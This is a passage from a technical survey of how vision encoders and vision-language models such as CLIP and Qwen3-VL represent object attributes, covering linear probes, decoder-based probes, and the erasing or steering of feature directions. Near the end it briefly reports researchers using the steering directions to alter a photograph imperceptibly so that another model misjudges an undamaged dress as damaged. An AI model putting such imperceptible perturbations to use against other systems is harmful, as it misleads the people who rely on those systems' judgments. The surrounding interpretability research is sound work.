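| Tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| Made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

A photograph doesn't show how something tastes, so the probe for "tastes sweet" must rely on something that goes along with sweetness, most likely the look of certain foods. Oneata and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by measuring how far each attribute coincides with a single broad category, such as food or animals. For CLIP's image encoder, this measure correlated with the probes' scores at 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation between attributes. Individual errors also suggest shortcuts. The probes on both image encoders classified a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because tablecloths appear on tables.

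A probe can take the same shortcut with visible attributes, learning that bananas and lemons are yellow by recognising the fruit, even if the encoder represents colour poorly. Averaging over photographs makes this worse because it removes most of what distinguishes a green banana from a yellow one. These scores are therefore good evidence that encoders organise kinds of things much as people do, but a poor test of whether an encoder registers the colour of the particular object in an image. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's earlier success in reading attributes of unfamiliar concepts from VGG-19 is open to the same doubt, because a network can predict that an unfamiliar animal has a tail just by recognising it as an animal.

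### Binding in CLIP

In CLEVR, an object's shape gives no information about its colour, so recognising the object doesn't help a colour probe. Koishigarina and colleagues relied on this in the two-object scenes. Their probes read colours from CLIP's image embedding with 96% accuracy, although CLIP hardly used the pairings of colour and shape to choose captions.

Accuracy on images fell to around 60% as the number of objects grew to ten. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if the colours of all the cubes are right. In a scene with three or four cubes, a probe that got each colour right about 86% of the time would score roughly 60%.

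A second experiment hid one red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes with up to 35 objects. When CLIP itself chose between two captions, one of which mentioned the red sphere, its accuracy stayed at chance. An encoder could pass the classifier test without binding color to shape if it counted attributes exactly, because red objects outnumber cubes only when the red sphere is present, but such precise counting seems unlikely with 35 objects.

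CLIP can't use what the probes can read because of how it scores captions. It takes the dot product of the image embedding and the text embedding, so information helps only if both encoders store it along the same directions. Take a made-up image embedding (3, 1, 0), in which the 3 stands for the colours and shapes present and the 1 for their pairing. If the text encoder stores the pairing in the third position instead, the correct caption is (3, 0, 1) and the one with the pairing swapped is (3, 0, −1). Both have a dot product of 9 with the image, although each embedding contains the pairing. A matrix that moves the third number of the text embedding into second place changes the products to 10 and 8, so the correct caption scores higher.

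Koishigarina and colleagues learned a matrix of this kind without changing either encoder. On new CLEVR scenes, CLIP's accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75, as the explanation predicts.

The experiment distinguishes the information that can be read from the embeddings from the information CLIP uses, because the images and frozen embeddings stay the same and only the method of reading them changes. The failure must therefore lie in how CLIP compares image and text embeddings. Buettner and Kovashka's searches may have failed for the same reason. When CLIP returned the wrong object for a phrase like "red car", its image features may still have contained the colour.

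The explanation is less certain for photographs. On a test of attributes in real images, a matrix trained on captioned photographs raised CLIP's accuracy only from 63% to 69%. Retraining all of CLIP on the same photographs raised it to 71%, so keeping the encoders frozen explains little of the remaining gap. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

### Late layers and outputs

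In a vision-language model, the attributes pass through many more layers before the model answers. Fedzechkina and colleagues probed these layers and also the logits, the scores that the model gives to each word it could write next. These are the results for the target's attributes when Qwen3-VL-8B answered their yes-or-no questions about CLEVR scenes:

| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size |
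|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 84% | 89% |
| About 500 to 600 highest logits | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| About 30 to 40 highest logits | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 50% | 56% |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 50% |

Two other models gave similar results, with 83% and 85% accuracy for size in their best hidden layers. The pictures included versions with heavy noise, so accuracy on clean ones is probably higher.

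At least 88.7% of the questions contained an adjective, presumably often the colour, and the probes were less accurate on attributes that weren't in the question. They reached 100% accuracy on shape, but every question included the shape, so this score doesn't measure vision.

Hidden layers also carried information about objects the question wasn't about. Probes estimated the number of background objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for guessing. They detected which colours, shapes, sizes and materials were present in the background with 65% to 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The attribute probes only had to detect that, say, some background object was red, so they don't test binding.

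The logits are part of the model's output, so the output depends on the target's size even when the question doesn't mention size. But the two logits that mostly decide the answer contain almost no information about size. So "using an attribute" has to mean using it for a particular answer.

### When a probe has few labels

CLEVR supplies as many labelled objects as an experimenter wants. In photographs, labels are scarcer, and colours and materials tend to go with certain kinds of object. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects probes on Qwen3-VL-4B.

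They compared ordinary trained probes with a probe derived from the model's own language decoder, the part that reads the image tokens and writes the answer. It takes four steps:

1. Show the model an object and ask, for example, which word best describes its colour.
2. Calculate how much a small change in each number of the object's tokens would change the decoder's output just before it chooses a word. These rates of change form a matrix J.
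3. Average J over a few photographs.
4. For a new object, compute a score for each possible answer t,

z(t) = w(t) · J(v − v₀),

where v is the average of the object's tokens, v₀ is the same average over the example photographs, and w(t) is the vector that the model uses to score the word t. If raising one number in v by 0.1 would raise the score of "yellow" by 0.2, that number has a weight of 2 in the probe for yellow. The method needs a question but no labels on the photographs.

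For each type of attribute, the probes had to choose among its four most common values, so guessing would give about 25%. They had 16 photographs per value:

| Reader | Colour | Material | Shape | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| Decoder-based probe | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 78.7% |
| The model's own answers | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 82.3% |

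The trained probe scored higher than the model at naming objects but 35 points lower on colour. De Senneville and colleagues explain that a probe with few labels relies on the most prominent information in the features, which is the object's identity. If several of the 16 yellow things are taxis, the probe may learn to recognise taxis. They didn't test this with objects balanced across colours, but the explanation fits the scores well.

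The model identified colour correctly 90% of the time from the same tokens the trained probe used. An experimenter who had only that probe might have concluded that colour is hard to read from these features. The decoder-based probe is closer to what the model does, but is still an approximation. When it chose among the same four values, it agreed with the model's answer about colour for 74% of objects.

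### Erasing or steering a direction

Probes can't show whether a model uses an attribute, but changing the features can. Song and colleagues did this by adding an attribute's direction to an object's tokens, which is called steering. Erasing instead removes the part of a feature vector v that lies along the attribute's direction d (scaled to length 1),

v′ = v − (v · d)d,

and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

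Suppose that d = (0.6, 0.8) stands for red and that an apple's vector is (5, 5). Their dot product is 7, so subtracting 7d erases red and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with d is zero. If the model no longer outputs "red", it was relying on that direction. If it still does, it may read the colour from another direction or infer it from the type of fruit.

Erasing red can also have side effects. In the example, it cuts the first number from 5 to 0.8, so if the model uses that number to recognise an apple, it may no longer recognise one. Directions learned from photographs are likely to overlap in this way because, for example, red things are often apples.

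de Senneville and colleagues tried removing a direction in a well-known picture of a man ironing on the back of a taxi. The model had answered that another taxi in the scene was moving, and cited its motion blur. When they removed the direction for "blurry" from that taxi's tokens, the model answered that it had stopped. The question wasn't about blur, so the model evidently used blur to work out something else. This is a single picture, however. In a related test, they steered the taxi towards "parked" but left the blur in place, and the model invented a cause for the blur.

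In their larger test, they steered the tokens of objects in photographs towards a different colour, material, shape or name. They moved each object's tokens by a distance equal to the length of its average token, and counted a success if the model's answer changed to the intended one.

| Source of the direction | Colour | Material | Shape | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, 16 photographs per value | 26.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 9.7% |
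| Trained probe, 256 photographs per value | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Decoder-based probe, 16 photographs per value | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 43.8% |

The trained probe identified an object's name 86.8% of the time, but steering along its directions changed the name as intended less than 10% of the time. A direction can therefore be very good for reading an attribute but of little use for changing the model's answer.

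The decoder-based method chooses the directions that most affect the answer, so its success in changing answers is less surprising than it looks. A changed answer doesn't prove that real yellow objects differ from others along the same direction. de Senneville and colleagues also used their method to alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a different model then judged an undamaged dress to be in poor condition. The direction for "damaged" can evidently change an answer without any visible damage. The directions can also be used to read attributes from the features, with 72.5% accuracy on colour, which is better evidence that they correspond to real attributes.

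To compare side effects, the researchers set the strength for each method so that steering succeeded 40% of the time. Across colour, material, shape and activity, the decoder-based directions changed answers about unrelated attributes in 4.3% of cases and the object's name in 8.7%. For directions from probes trained on 256 photographs per value, the rates were 5.9% and 10.9%. Side effects are probably more common at the full strength used for the success rates in the table.

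### Colour, shape and size

The two approaches agree on colour in rendered scenes. Künkele and Dobnik's network scored 95% at finding the target from a colour word, and the probes on CLIP reached 96%. The encoders differ (ResNet-101 and a vision transformer), but in both cases a simple readout could extract colours tied to particular objects. The conflicting results on colour come from differences in how the features are read. CLIP's caption matching fails where a probe succeeds, while on photographs a probe trained with few labels does worse than the model itself, which succeeds.

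Shape is also easy to read in rendered scenes. Künkele and Dobnik's sender named it correctly about 98% of the time. The probes on CLIP support this indirectly, since they could recover the cube's colour only if the embedding distinguished the cube from the other object. In photographs, both approaches give lower scores for shape. Shape had the lowest accuracy of the four attribute types in the model's own answers in de Senneville and colleagues' tests, and Qwen3-VL 8B reached only 64% with the target marked in Xing and colleagues' experiment. The labels may partly explain the lower scores, as they may have for Liu and colleagues' attribute predictor.

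The approaches seem to conflict most on size. Künkele and Dobnik concluded that it was the hardest attribute to learn, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could read it from hidden states with 89% accuracy. Allowing for guessing, that is 78% of the way from chance to a perfect score, close to the 83% for colour. The probe result fits the explanation that the sender's main difficulty was deciding when to mention size, but can't confirm it, because the vision-language model is much larger than ResNet-101 and some of its prompts named the size.

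Neither approach provides much evidence about size in photographs. The hardest attribute for the probes of Oneata and colleagues was "different sizes", but this describes how much a kind of thing varies in size, and averaging over photographs largely removes that variation. A better test would need labels that specify what each object's size is being compared with, since a large mug is smaller than a small dog.
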